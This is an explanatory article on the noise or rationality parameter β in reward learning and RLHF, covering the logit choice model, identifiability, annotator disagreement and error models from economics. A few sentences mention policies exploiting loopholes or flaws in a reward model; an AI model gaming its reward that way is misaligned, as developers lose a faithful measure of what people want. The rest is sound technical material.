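# Estimating how noisy human choosers are when inferring rewards from their preferences

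## What the noise parameter is and where it enters reward learning

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. It produces a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes people value more. People choose imperfectly, so most methods assume that a person usually, but not always, picks the option with the higher reward. One number, the noise parameter, sets how often the person errs. Machine-learning researchers call it the rationality parameter or inverse temperature and often write it β, while economists call it the scale parameter. It appears, often unmentioned, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers.

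*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example of such a judgment from the PRISM dataset. Someone asked two language models whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator, the person who compares the outputs, preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

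The annotator's choice does not prove that the Ramaphosa answer is better, though a developer could record it that way. The annotator may have known who held the office, or may just have liked the longer and more careful-looking reply. Someone in a hurry, or someone who had not followed South African politics for a decade, could have chosen the other answer. The label also doesn't record whether one answer was far better or the two were nearly tied. Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples or weights on different occasions does not always give the same verdict.

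### The logit choice model

Suppose option A has reward r_A and option B has reward r_B, and write Δ = r_A − r_B for the reward gap. The logit choice model gives the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

For pairs, statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and researchers in robotics and AI call it the Boltzmann-rational model.

One derivation starts with a person who always picks whichever option seems better at the moment, but whose impression of each option is off by a random amount. The impression of A is r_A + ε_A and the impression of B is r_B + ε_B. Let the two errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With scale T, the chance that an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/T)), and the standard deviation is about 1.28T. The person picks A whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + Δ. If ε_A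 happens to equal x, this has probability exp(−exp(−(x + Δ)/T)). What remains is to average over all values of x, weighting each by its density. The substitution t = exp(−x/T) reduces the average to an elementary integral over t from 0 to infinity:

∫ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−Δ/T))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

This is the logit formula with β = 1/T, where T is the temperature. A higher temperature means larger errors of impression and noisier choices. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) work through an equivalent integral and collect more than a dozen other derivations.

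At β = 0 the reward gap drops out of the formula and the person chooses at random. At β = 1 a gap of one unit gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the better option, however small the gap. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that each choice then becomes a hard constraint, so the learner must discard every reward function that ranks the rejected option higher. One mistaken choice would then permanently eliminate the true reward function, whereas with a finite β it would only make that function less likely.

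| Reward gap Δ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

*Probability of picking the better option under the logit choice model.*

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because β and Δ enter only as a product, and choices reveal only that product.

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in odds. The odds of picking A rather than B are exp(Δ/T), so doubling the temperature takes their square root. If an annotator judges a pair correctly 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this example to explain its simulated annotators, whose labels help correct a faulty reward function in a small grid environment.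 The method performed as well at a temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2. The result at 1.1 is unsurprising, since that temperature only lowers accuracy on the example pair from 90% to 88%.

β also fixes how much a label is worth as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely: A is better by one unit, or B is better by one unit. With β = 1, one label for A raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and three independent labels for A raise it to 95%. With β = 2 a single label is enough for 88%. With β = 0.5, three unanimous labels reach only 82%. A developer who assumes too high a β will therefore trust a handful of clicks too much.

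### Origins of the formula

Thurstone supposed that each item evokes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined his psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version of his law, every item has the same spread of impressions, and that spread is the scale's unit of value. Reward modellers who fix β at 1 do much the same thing. Normal errors give a slightly different curve from the logit, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

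The logit version first appeared in a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it without any mention of errors, from the assumption that the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. For pairs, the formula implies that odds multiply along a chain, which an analyst can check without knowing any of the rewards. If people choose A over B at 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1.

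The economist Daniel McFadden linked the formula to utility maximisation in 1974. He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. Others had already shown that Gumbel-type errors produce the logit formula. According to Kenneth Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), McFadden proved the converse, that logit probabilities imply such errors.

It is less clear why errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale from 1967. The distribution of an impression tends to the normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, but often tends to the Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. It is hard to say which better describes someone comparing two essays. People probably use the formula more for its convenience than for this rationale, since the probabilities have a simple closed form.

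Jeon and colleagues justify the logit rule by bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The one with the greatest entropy, and so the one that adds no further assumption, is the logit rule with the single value of β that matches ε. If two options differ in reward by 2, an average loss of 0.2 means an error rate of 10%, which requires β ≈ 1.1. A loss of 1 means choosing at random, or β = 0, and a larger loss requires a negative β, which describes a person who tends to pick the worse option. This argument justifies the shape of the rule for one set of options, but it is a separate assumption that β stays constant when the options change. With a gap of 1, for example, the same average loss of 0.2 implies β ≈ 1.4.

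### From comparisons to a trained policy

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace modern RLHF to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Both groups were responding to the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. A hand-written reward often has loopholes that a learning system will find when it maximises the reward. People can compare two behaviours far more easily than they can write down what makes one good.

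For language models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons: a prompt, two answers, and an annotator's choice between them. Next they fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally they use reinforcement learning to train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to score well on the reward model. This last step maximises

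expected reward − κ · (divergence from the starting policy)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that splitting the work this way lets developers fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it by itself, and then use it to score behaviour that no human has labelled.

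β enters when developers fit the reward model. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) under the logit formula. Suppose the reward model currently scores the chosen answer one unit below the rejected one. With β = 0.5 that disagreement costs 0.97, with β = 1 it costs 1.31, and with β = 2 it costs 2.13. The higher the assumed β, the harder training pushes the reward model to agree with each label. At β = 0 every label costs 0.69 whatever the rewards are, and the reward model learns nothing.

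In practice, researchers rarely give β this much attention. Liu and colleagues leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) derive the choice probabilities from Gumbel errors with a general temperature, then set the temperature to 1 "for simplicity". In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say that β is usually treated as a fixed constant.

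Fixing β at 1 is reasonable if rewards have no natural unit, because doing so just chooses a unit. The choice-modelling researcher Michel Bierlaire calls this a common normalisation, but also warns in *Note on the scale parameter* that a parameter can exist even when the data do not identify it, and that people should remember this when they apply the model. In RLHF, the model is applied at the policy stage, where the learned rewards are weighed against the κ penalty, so their size matters as well as their order.

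Many RLHF papers use the letter β for a different quantity in the policy stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), for instance, uses it for the setting that controls how far the trained policy drifts from its starting point. The paper also calls this setting an inverse temperature, but it is unrelated to how reliably annotators choose.

### What counts as noise

The mathematics treats ε as a random number without specifying its source, which psychologists and economists have disagreed about from the start. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychological tradition regards choice itself as probabilistic. In McFadden's approach, each person chooses deterministically, and the randomness reflects what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both readings lead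 to the same formula, but they have different consequences for a developer. If annotators waver, a developer can average out their errors by asking each of them the same question several times. This will not work if annotators have steady but different tastes, because each will keep giving the same answer. The "noise" is then disagreement between annotators, which the developer might want to respect.

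Several things can make an annotator's label differ from what the reward gap alone would predict. An inattentive annotator may occasionally click at random, on easy pairs as well as hard ones, and analysts often model these clicks separately as a tremble. Difficulty also varies between comparisons. Judging two long proofs takes more skill than judging two greetings, so the same annotator can be reliable on some prompts and close to guessing on others. An annotator's tastes can also shift between sessions.

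An annotator can also be attentive and still have only a rough idea of what each option is worth. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (Woodford, 2022) starts from laboratory experiments in which subjects choose between gambles. Their choices are random even when the payoffs and probabilities are stated, and the choice probabilities vary systematically with the gambles. The logit model fits a person who values each option exactly and errs only when comparing the values. Woodford argues that much of the noise arises earlier, when the mind registers the amounts themselves. In a model by Khaw and colleagues, people choose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They try to maximise expected money, but their internal record of each sum is imprecise, and they sensibly correct for this by leaning towards amounts they regard as typical. This correction makes them turn down some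 gambles that are worth more than the sure sum, so they reach 50-50 only when the gamble is worth noticeably more. A logit model in expected money puts that point at exactly Δ = 0. This kind of noise biases choices as well as making them random, and no value of β can reproduce the bias.

Other apparent noise comes from the reward model. An annotator may respond to an answer's tone, or to another property that the reward model's internal features do not capture. Dong and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which annotators prefer the first to the third only one time in three. A reward model whose features do not distinguish the first answer from the third must give them equal rewards and predict 50%. Better features would show that some of this apparent noise is preference. An estimate of β therefore reflects both the annotators and the reward model.

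Better features only partly fix that example. As a group, the annotators also prefer the first answer to the second, and the second to the third, each two thirds of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. No reward function can reproduce a cycle of preferences at any positive β.

The formula fits systematic bias worst. When β is above zero, it always gives the better option more than an even chance of being chosen, so if most annotators make the same mistake, the fitted reward will be higher for the wrong option. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. Subjects read about a woman with a history of activism and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second description, which cannot be more probable because it is a special case of the first. More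 labels from the same population would only reinforce the error. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β between 0 and 1, close to 0 where another language model judges the annotator's choice likely to be biased. This reduces the weight of a suspect label but never reverses the preference it records.

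## What choices can and cannot reveal about noise

Suppose an annotator compares the same two answers many times and picks the better one 88% of the time. The log-odds of that choice, log(0.88/0.12), are about 2, so under the logit choice model βΔ ≈ 2, where Δ is the reward gap between the answers and a lower β means noisier choices. The annotator could have β = 2 and a reward gap of 1, β = 1 and a gap of 2, or β = 0.1 and a gap of 20. Another thousand labels would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would not separate β from Δ.

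Comparing more answers does not help identify β either, because multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves the product of β and each reward unchanged, and therefore every choice probability too. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, which is a reward the researcher already knows.

Even the sign of β is an assumption. The values β = −2 and Δ = −1 also multiply to 2, and they describe someone who values the other answer more but usually picks this one by mistake. The choices alone do not rule out that reading, though most people would dismiss it. The LessWrong post *normative assumptions regret* treats behaviour as the output of a planning procedure applied to a reward, and argues more generally that behaviour cannot establish either of them without assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

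### Comparing annotators who share a reward

Suppose a second annotator judges the same two answers and picks the better one 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. If both annotators see the same reward gap, dividing the first annotator's log-odds of about 2 by the second's cancels the gap and shows that the first annotator's β is twice the second's. The choices determine this ratio but not the absolute values, since β values of 2 and 1 with a gap of 1 fit the data exactly as well as values of 1 and 0.5 with a gap of 2. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to estimate the ratios between annotators along with the rewards, without extra calibration data.

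The ratio depends on the annotators sharing a reward, which other pairs of answers can partly test. If they share a reward and each has a constant β, the first annotator's log-odds should be twice the second's on every pair. On a pair where the first chooses correctly 95% of the time, the second should choose correctly about 81% of the time. If both choose correctly 95% of the time, some part of the model is wrong.

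However, halving all of a person's rewards has the same effect on their choices as halving their β, so the check cannot tell the two apart, no matter how many pairs it uses. "Sharing a reward" therefore has to mean sharing its size as well as its order.

### Arbitrary units in choice experiments

Economists have the same problem in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options that differ in a few attributes. The analyst estimates how much weight people put on each attribute, but every estimate is multiplied by β, the scale factor. To compare two groups, the analyst usually fixes one group's scale at 1 and estimates the other's relative to it. Which group gets the 1 doesn't affect the fit, but Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show that it can greatly affect what readers conclude.

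In one simulated example, two groups of 5,000 people chose between options with four attributes. Group A cared about all four. Group B ignored attributes 1 and 2, put half as much weight as group A on attributes 3 and 4, and made errors about 1.8 times as large. The usual statistical test against fitting the groups separately did not reject a model that gave both groups the same weights and let only the scale differ.

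| | Group A's scale fixed at 1 | Group B's scale fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of group A | 1 | 3.16 |
| Scale of group B | 0.32 | 1 |
| Weight on attribute 1 | 0.12 (significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Weight on attribute 2 | −0.12 (significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Weight on attribute 3 | 0.43 (significant) | 0.14 (significant) |
| Weight on attribute 4 | −0.41 (significant) | −0.13 (significant) |
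| Log-likelihood | −10,929.05 | −10,929.05 |

*One fitted model reported in two ways, from the simulation by Davis and colleagues.*

The right-hand column is closer to the truth about group B. A reader who saw only the left-hand column would think that everyone cares about all four attributes and that group B is just less consistent. Significance changes because the uncertainty in each rescaled weight includes the uncertainty in the estimated scale. In another simulation, where the data determined the scale more precisely, rescaling made little difference to significance.

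The fitted ratio of 3.16 also overstates how much noisier Group B was, since its errors were only 1.8 times as large. Most of the remaining difference comes from Group B's weaker preferences, which the model could only represent as more noise. A researcher who gives each annotator a separate β but assumes one reward for all of them could also mistake weak preferences for noise.

The problem also arises with real respondents. Davis and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile, who picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. One model put a quarter of them in a consistent group and the rest in an erratic one. The paper reports this model under four normalisations, all with the same likelihood. The weight on one reason is 1.296, 0.084, 0.022 or 0.001, while the scale factor for the consistent group's "most important"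 choices is 1, 15.5, 57.7 or 895. People seem to distinguish between several reasons under the first normalisation but to choose at random under the last.

Even the ratio between two groups' scales can be impossible to estimate. In a survey of 318 people about conservation schemes, Davis and colleagues separated out 68 who seemed to have answered at random. When they fixed the other group's scale at 1, they estimated the random group's at about 0.00000002. They then fixed the random group's scale at 1 and estimated the other group's at 72,671, far from the reciprocal of the first estimate, which is about 50 million. The estimates can differ this much because any sufficiently small ratio predicts random answers equally well. They also could not reject the hypothesis that the two groups had the same preferences, since random answers are compatible with any preferences.

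Davis and colleagues recommend that analysts report each group's scale factor and rescaled weights. The journal version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, gives examples of published papers that make the mistake this reporting is meant to prevent.

### Anchoring the absolute value

To estimate β itself, a researcher needs at least one reward gap whose size is known independently of the choices. One way to get it is to tell people which reward to pursue, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes. Another is to use money. If 73% of the time someone picks the option worth £1 more than the other, β is 1 per pound, or 0.01 per penny. This assumes that an extra pound is worth the same however much is at stake.

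A researcher can also fix the reward unit by convention. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) study a person who chooses between lotteries and whose utility rises more slowly as the sums get larger. They point out that choices cannot separate the utility function from the noise, so they set the utility of winning nothing to 0 and the utility of the largest prize to 1. They then fit utility divided by the temperature, a curve that starts at 0 and reaches 1/T, or β, at the largest prize.

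Suppose the largest prize is £100 and the fitted curve ends at 8. Then β = 8, and if two lotteries differ in expected utility by a quarter of the full range, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. If the curve is at 5.6 for a £50 prize, a researcher who used £50 as the largest prize and set its utility to 1 would report β = 5.6 for the same person making the same choices. Estimates of β are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same endpoints. Comparing two people also requires assuming that the full range is worth the same to both.

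*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that sequences of actions do not fully determine the reward, even when β is known. For example, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting, changes the reward function but not the person's behaviour.

### Noise or disagreement

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows each person's choice probabilities. But preference datasets often contain only one label per person for each comparison, sometimes with no record of who gave it. Very different populations could produce the same split of labels, such as 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B.

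| Population | Two different people agree | One person agrees with their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 58% | 58% |
| Half pick A with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.5 | 58% | 66% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and guess | 58% | 70% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 58% | 100% |

*Four populations that all give a 70/30 split.*

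The 58% in the top row is the chance of two votes for A (0.49) plus the chance of two votes for B (0.09). The bottom row has settled disagreement and no noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall split, and that repeated labels reveal how much of the disagreement is persistent. Let p be a person's probability of picking A. Two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the difference is exactly twice the variance of p across people. In the bottom row the variance is 0.21, so the difference is 42 percentage points.

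Repeated labels do not show whether someone who picks each option half the time is torn or has no preference. To distinguish the two, Saravanan and colleagues suggest letting annotators abstain. In their simulations, a rule given only anonymous labels did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the labels, personalise, or ask further questions. It needed both repeated labels and abstentions to choose reliably.

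Published agreement rates are ambiguous in the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model project in which annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the annotators interchangeable, each would pick the more popular answer with probability 0.84, which means βΔ ≈ 1.7. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody erred and 16% of annotators consistently preferred the less popular answer in each comparison. How often one person repeats the same choice is more informative. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75–85% of the time, which would put βΔ between about 1.8 and 2.4 if every choice were equally hard.

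The argument from repeated labels assumes that the two labels are independent given the person's tastes, but an annotator who remembers the first answer may just give it again, which would make a noisy choice look like a strong preference. Small samples also give imprecise agreement rates. With 100 repeated pairs, the standard error on a rate near 60% is about 5 percentage points, too large to separate the top two rows of the table with confidence.

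For most practical methods, fitting a better model to the anonymous labels does not remove the need for repeats. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of reward gaps across annotators without information about the annotators. An M-estimator is any method that picks its estimate by minimising a sum of losses, one for each data point, and maximum likelihood is an example. With unlimited anonymous data, that sum depends on the population only through the average probability of choosing A over B, so all four populations in the table would get the same estimate.

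Two labels from the same person are enough to estimate approximately how much the reward gap varies across people. Shirali and colleagues' formula divides the variance of p, estimated from the repeated labels, by the squared slope of the logit curve at the average reward gap. For the population with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and with β = 1, this gives a variance of 1.14, compared with a true value of 1.21. With β = 0.5 the same choices would imply a true variance four times as large, so repeated labels do not remove the need for an anchor. Nor can we tell from them whether the people at 0.9 see a larger gap or have a higher β. Labels on many other questions help to distinguish these, since a person with a low β should be erratic on all of them. But Davis and colleagues cite a warning from the choice modellers Hess and Rose that the two can remain indistinguishable even in models that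 allow for both.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons also cannot reveal which answer has the higher average reward across people. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, say 100, and add indifferent people until the original members are 1% of the total. Every answer's average reward is unchanged, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Larger multipliers bring the labels arbitrarily close to pure chance. In a less extreme example, 90% of people prefer one answer by 0.5 in reward, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The offensive answer wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.6 lower.

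The level of noise can change which of two answers ranks higher. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the population gives two answers rewards of 6 and 1, the other half gives them 3 and 9, and everyone gives a third answer 4. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, ranks the first answer above the second at a temperature of 1 and below it at a temperature of 2, even though everyone's rewards stay the same.

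Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats would correct the average, assuming that β is known and the same for everyone. One of their methods estimates each person's reward gap from that person's repeated choices and then averages over people. Because the log-odds of the observed choices are infinite when someone chooses the same way every time, they use a finite formula whose bias shrinks quickly with more repeats. If the true βΔ is 1, the formula's average estimate is 0.69 with two repeats and 0.93 with five. In the worst case, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward to detect. Few datasets have even that many. LM Arena, a site where visitors compare language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by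 January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user, including votes on different comparisons.

### Which quantity a project needs

If annotators are alike and a developer only wants to rank answers or predict the annotators' next choices, the product of β and the reward is enough, and fixing β at 1 does no harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data would yield a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Doubling every reward does not change the optimal policies, so identifiability in this sense does not require knowing β separately.

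A developer who pools labels from annotators of different reliability needs the ratios. In the opening example, a label from the 88% annotator shifts the log-odds by 2 and a label from the 73% annotator shifts them by 1, so two labels from the second annotator balance one from the first. This weighting does not require knowing Δ, but it assumes the annotators share a reward, so it is worth collecting some repeated labels first. Without them, the developer may give people less weight for having milder or different tastes.

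Absolute β matters for comparing the learned reward with a quantity from outside the data, such as a cost in money, or for predicting how often people will err at stakes they have not yet faced. The KL penalty in RLHF also involves comparing the reward with an outside quantity, but developers can choose κ by trying several values, so they don't need to know β if it is the same everywhere. If β differs between kinds of prompt, no single κ can compensate for all of them.

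## Choosing an error model and fitting it to choices

To predict how often someone will err at a reward gap they have not yet faced, a researcher needs both a value for β and a rule for how errors depend on the gap. The logit choice model is one such rule. Economists who study choices between gambles have tried several, including two very different ones in papers that looked for the theory of risky choice that best fits people's decisions. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people have the same chance of making a mistake on every question, however easy. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, added a random error to the difference in value between two gambles, so mistakes become rare when one gamble is much better.

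### Maximum likelihood step by step

Suppose a researcher knows the reward gaps and has 100 choices from one annotator. The annotator chose correctly 35 times out of 50 at a gap of 1 and 46 times out of 50 at a gap of 3. The maximum likelihood estimate of β is the value that makes these choices most probable.

Write p(Δ) for the logit model's probability of a correct choice at a gap of Δ. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 choices and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood:

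35 log p(1) + 15 log(1 − p(1)) + 46 log p(3) + 4 log(1 − p(3))

The researcher then tries different values of β.

| β | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0 | −69.3 |
| 0.5 | −47.3 |
| 0.82 | −44.5 |
| 1 | −45.1 |
| 1.5 | −51.1 |

At the peak the slope is zero, which means that

1 · (35 − 50 p(1)) + 3 · (46 − 50 p(3)) = 0

Each bracket is the number of correct choices minus the number expected under the model, and is weighted by its gap. The solution is β ≈ 0.82, which gives expected counts of 34.7 correct choices at a gap of 1 and 46.1 at a gap of 3. The two halves of the data give similar estimates when fitted separately, 0.85 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

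The standard error depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. For the logit model, the curvature is the sum of Δ² · p(Δ) · (1 − p(Δ)) over all choices, here about 11 from the small gaps and 32 from the large ones. The standard error is 1/√43, or about 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. That is wide for 100 choices with known gaps, and it holds only if the choices are independent and share one β. If they came from ten annotators with different habits, the uncertainty would be larger.

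The same data can also be used to compare error models. A model with a constant error rate fits best at 19%, since 19 of the 100 choices were wrong. But the annotator's error rate fell from 30% to 8% as the gap grew, which a constant rate cannot reproduce. The constant-rate model has a log-likelihood of −48.6, so the data are about 60 times more probable under the logit model. Each model has one fitted parameter.

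### Trembles and the 10% assumption

If the annotator also makes 50 easy choices, at a gap of 10, and gets three wrong, those three errors worsen the model's fit at the smaller gaps. With β = 0.82, the logit model predicts about one error in 3,600 such choices. Maximum likelihood lowers β to 0.44 to make three errors plausible, and the refitted model then predicts 61% and 79% accuracy at gaps of 1 and 3, where the annotator's actual accuracy was 70% and 92%.

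A tremble repairs this. Let the annotator choose at random with probability ω and otherwise follow the logit model:

P(correct) = (1 − ω) · p(Δ) + ω/2

The best fit is now β ≈ 1.1 with ω ≈ 11%, and the predicted accuracies are within about a percentage point of the observed ones. The evidence for a tremble comes from mistakes that persist when the gap is large, so a dataset of only close calls contains almost no information about it.

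Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, included a tremble in an early RLHF system by assuming a 10% chance that the human chooser had responded at random. The choosers were contractors who compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, averaging three to five seconds per query. The researchers reasoned that people have some constant probability of error, which does not vanish when the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of random responses are correct by chance, so the model's predicted error rate never falls below 5%. They assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it from the contractors' answers.

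The 5% floor reduces how much the reward model learns from a surprising label. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 units above another and a contractor prefers the lower-scored one. Under the plain logit model, that label adds 10 to the training loss and produces a strong gradient toward shrinking the gap. With the floor, it adds at most 3, and the gradient is less than a thousandth as large. This protects the reward model from contractors' slips, but it also means that a correct label does little to fix the model when it is confidently wrong.

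Papers also describe trembles in two ways, as a chance of giving the opposite answer or as a chance of answering at random, so their rates can't be compared directly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two reward-learning methods on simulated annotators. One annotator followed the logit model with β = 1. Another chose the better clip except for a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer. A 10% chance of the opposite answer is equivalent to a 20% chance of a random one, twice Christiano and colleagues' figure. Both methods fitted the reward with a plain logit and no floor, and they did fairly well with error-free labels but often badly with either kind of error.

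### Other ways to model noise

When the choices are between gambles, the researcher must also decide whether to measure the gap in expected utility or in certainty equivalents. Expected utility (U in the table) is the average utility of a gamble's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The certainty equivalent (C) is the sure sum that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble. The table also uses u for the utility of a single prize and F for an S-shaped curve such as the logit.

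| Error model | Probability of choosing A over B | Errors that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (Fechner) error on utility | F(β · [U(A) − U(B)]) | Rarer as the utility gap grows, including when all prizes grow together |
| Additive error on certainty equivalents | F(β · [C(A) − C(B)]) | Rarer as the gap in money terms grows |
| Luce's ratio rule | U(A)^β / (U(A)^β + U(B)^β) | Dependent on the percentage gap only |
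| Tremble | (1 − ω) · P + ω/2, where P comes from another model | Persistent when the gap is very large |
| Contextual utility | F(β · [U(A) − U(B)] / [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)]) | More common when the prizes in the pair are further apart, for the same utility gap |
| Random preferences | Chance that tastes drawn afresh for this choice favour A | Common near the person's point of indifference, absent when one option is better for any tastes |

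The ratio rule and additive error give different predictions when the stakes rise. For example, someone who cares only about expected money might choose between gambles worth $2.00 and $1.80 on average. With additive error and β = 1 per dollar, they pick the better gamble 55% of the time, rising to 98% if every prize is multiplied by 20. Under the ratio rule with β = 7.5, the figure is 69% in both cases, because the rule is the logit model applied to the logarithm of utility, and multiplying both utilities by 20 leaves the difference between their logarithms unchanged. Awkwardly, the ratio rule also depends on the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary in expected-utility theory, so adding 10 to both original utilities lowers the 69% to 53%.

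Wilcox (2008) introduced contextual utility in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, published in the Journal of Econometrics in 2011. He borrowed the idea from perception research, which found that listeners asked to identify particular tones confuse them more often when the experiment uses a wider range of tones. Wilcox supposes that people likewise judge a gamble's value against the range of prizes in front of them, and that their errors grow in proportion to that range.

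In a random preference model, people never miscalculate, but their tastes shift from one choice to the next. The model therefore predicts that no one will choose a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than the alternative in any respect. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, point out that people sometimes do, though far less often than additive error alone would imply. They conclude that both kinds of noise are present. Adding a small tremble to random preferences would also allow a few such choices.

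### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Additive error on utility is perhaps the most natural of these models, but it has a serious flaw. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that it can predict that a more risk-averse person will choose the riskier option more often.

Suppose someone chooses between a sure £50 and a gamble that pays £90 or £10 with equal chances. Both options average £50, so anyone averse to risk should prefer the sure sum, and more risk-averse people should prefer it more reliably. A common formula for the utility of a prize x is x^(1−r)/(1−r), or log x when r = 1, where r = 0 means neutral about risk and a higher r means more averse. The sure sum's advantage in expected utility is 1.49 when r = 0.5, 0.51 when r = 1, and only 0.04 when r = 2. The utility curve flattens over this range of prizes as r rises, so all differences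 in utility shrink while the errors stay the same size.

| Error model | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive on utility, β = 1 | 50% | 18% | 38% | 49% |
| Additive on certainty equivalents, β = 0.1 per pound | 50% | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| Contextual utility, β = 10 | 50% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| Random preferences, r varying with standard deviation 1 | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

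*Predicted probability of choosing the gamble over the sure £50.*

In the top row, the person with r = 2 gambles almost as often as someone who doesn't mind risk. We also can't infer r from how often someone gambles, even if we know β, because a person who gambles 38% of the time could have r = 1 or be almost neutral, with r ≈ 0.03. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that estimates of risk aversion may be biased for this reason.

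They fix this by putting the randomness in the taste parameter, as random preferences do. A person with a higher typical r then always has a lower chance of choosing the riskier option. Certainty equivalents also work in this example, because the gamble is worth £40, £30 and £18 to the three risk-averse people and the sure sum is always worth £50. But certainty equivalents can fail when both options are gambles. If the two have the same worst prize, both certainty equivalents approach that prize as r rises, and the predicted choice probabilities move back towards 50-50.

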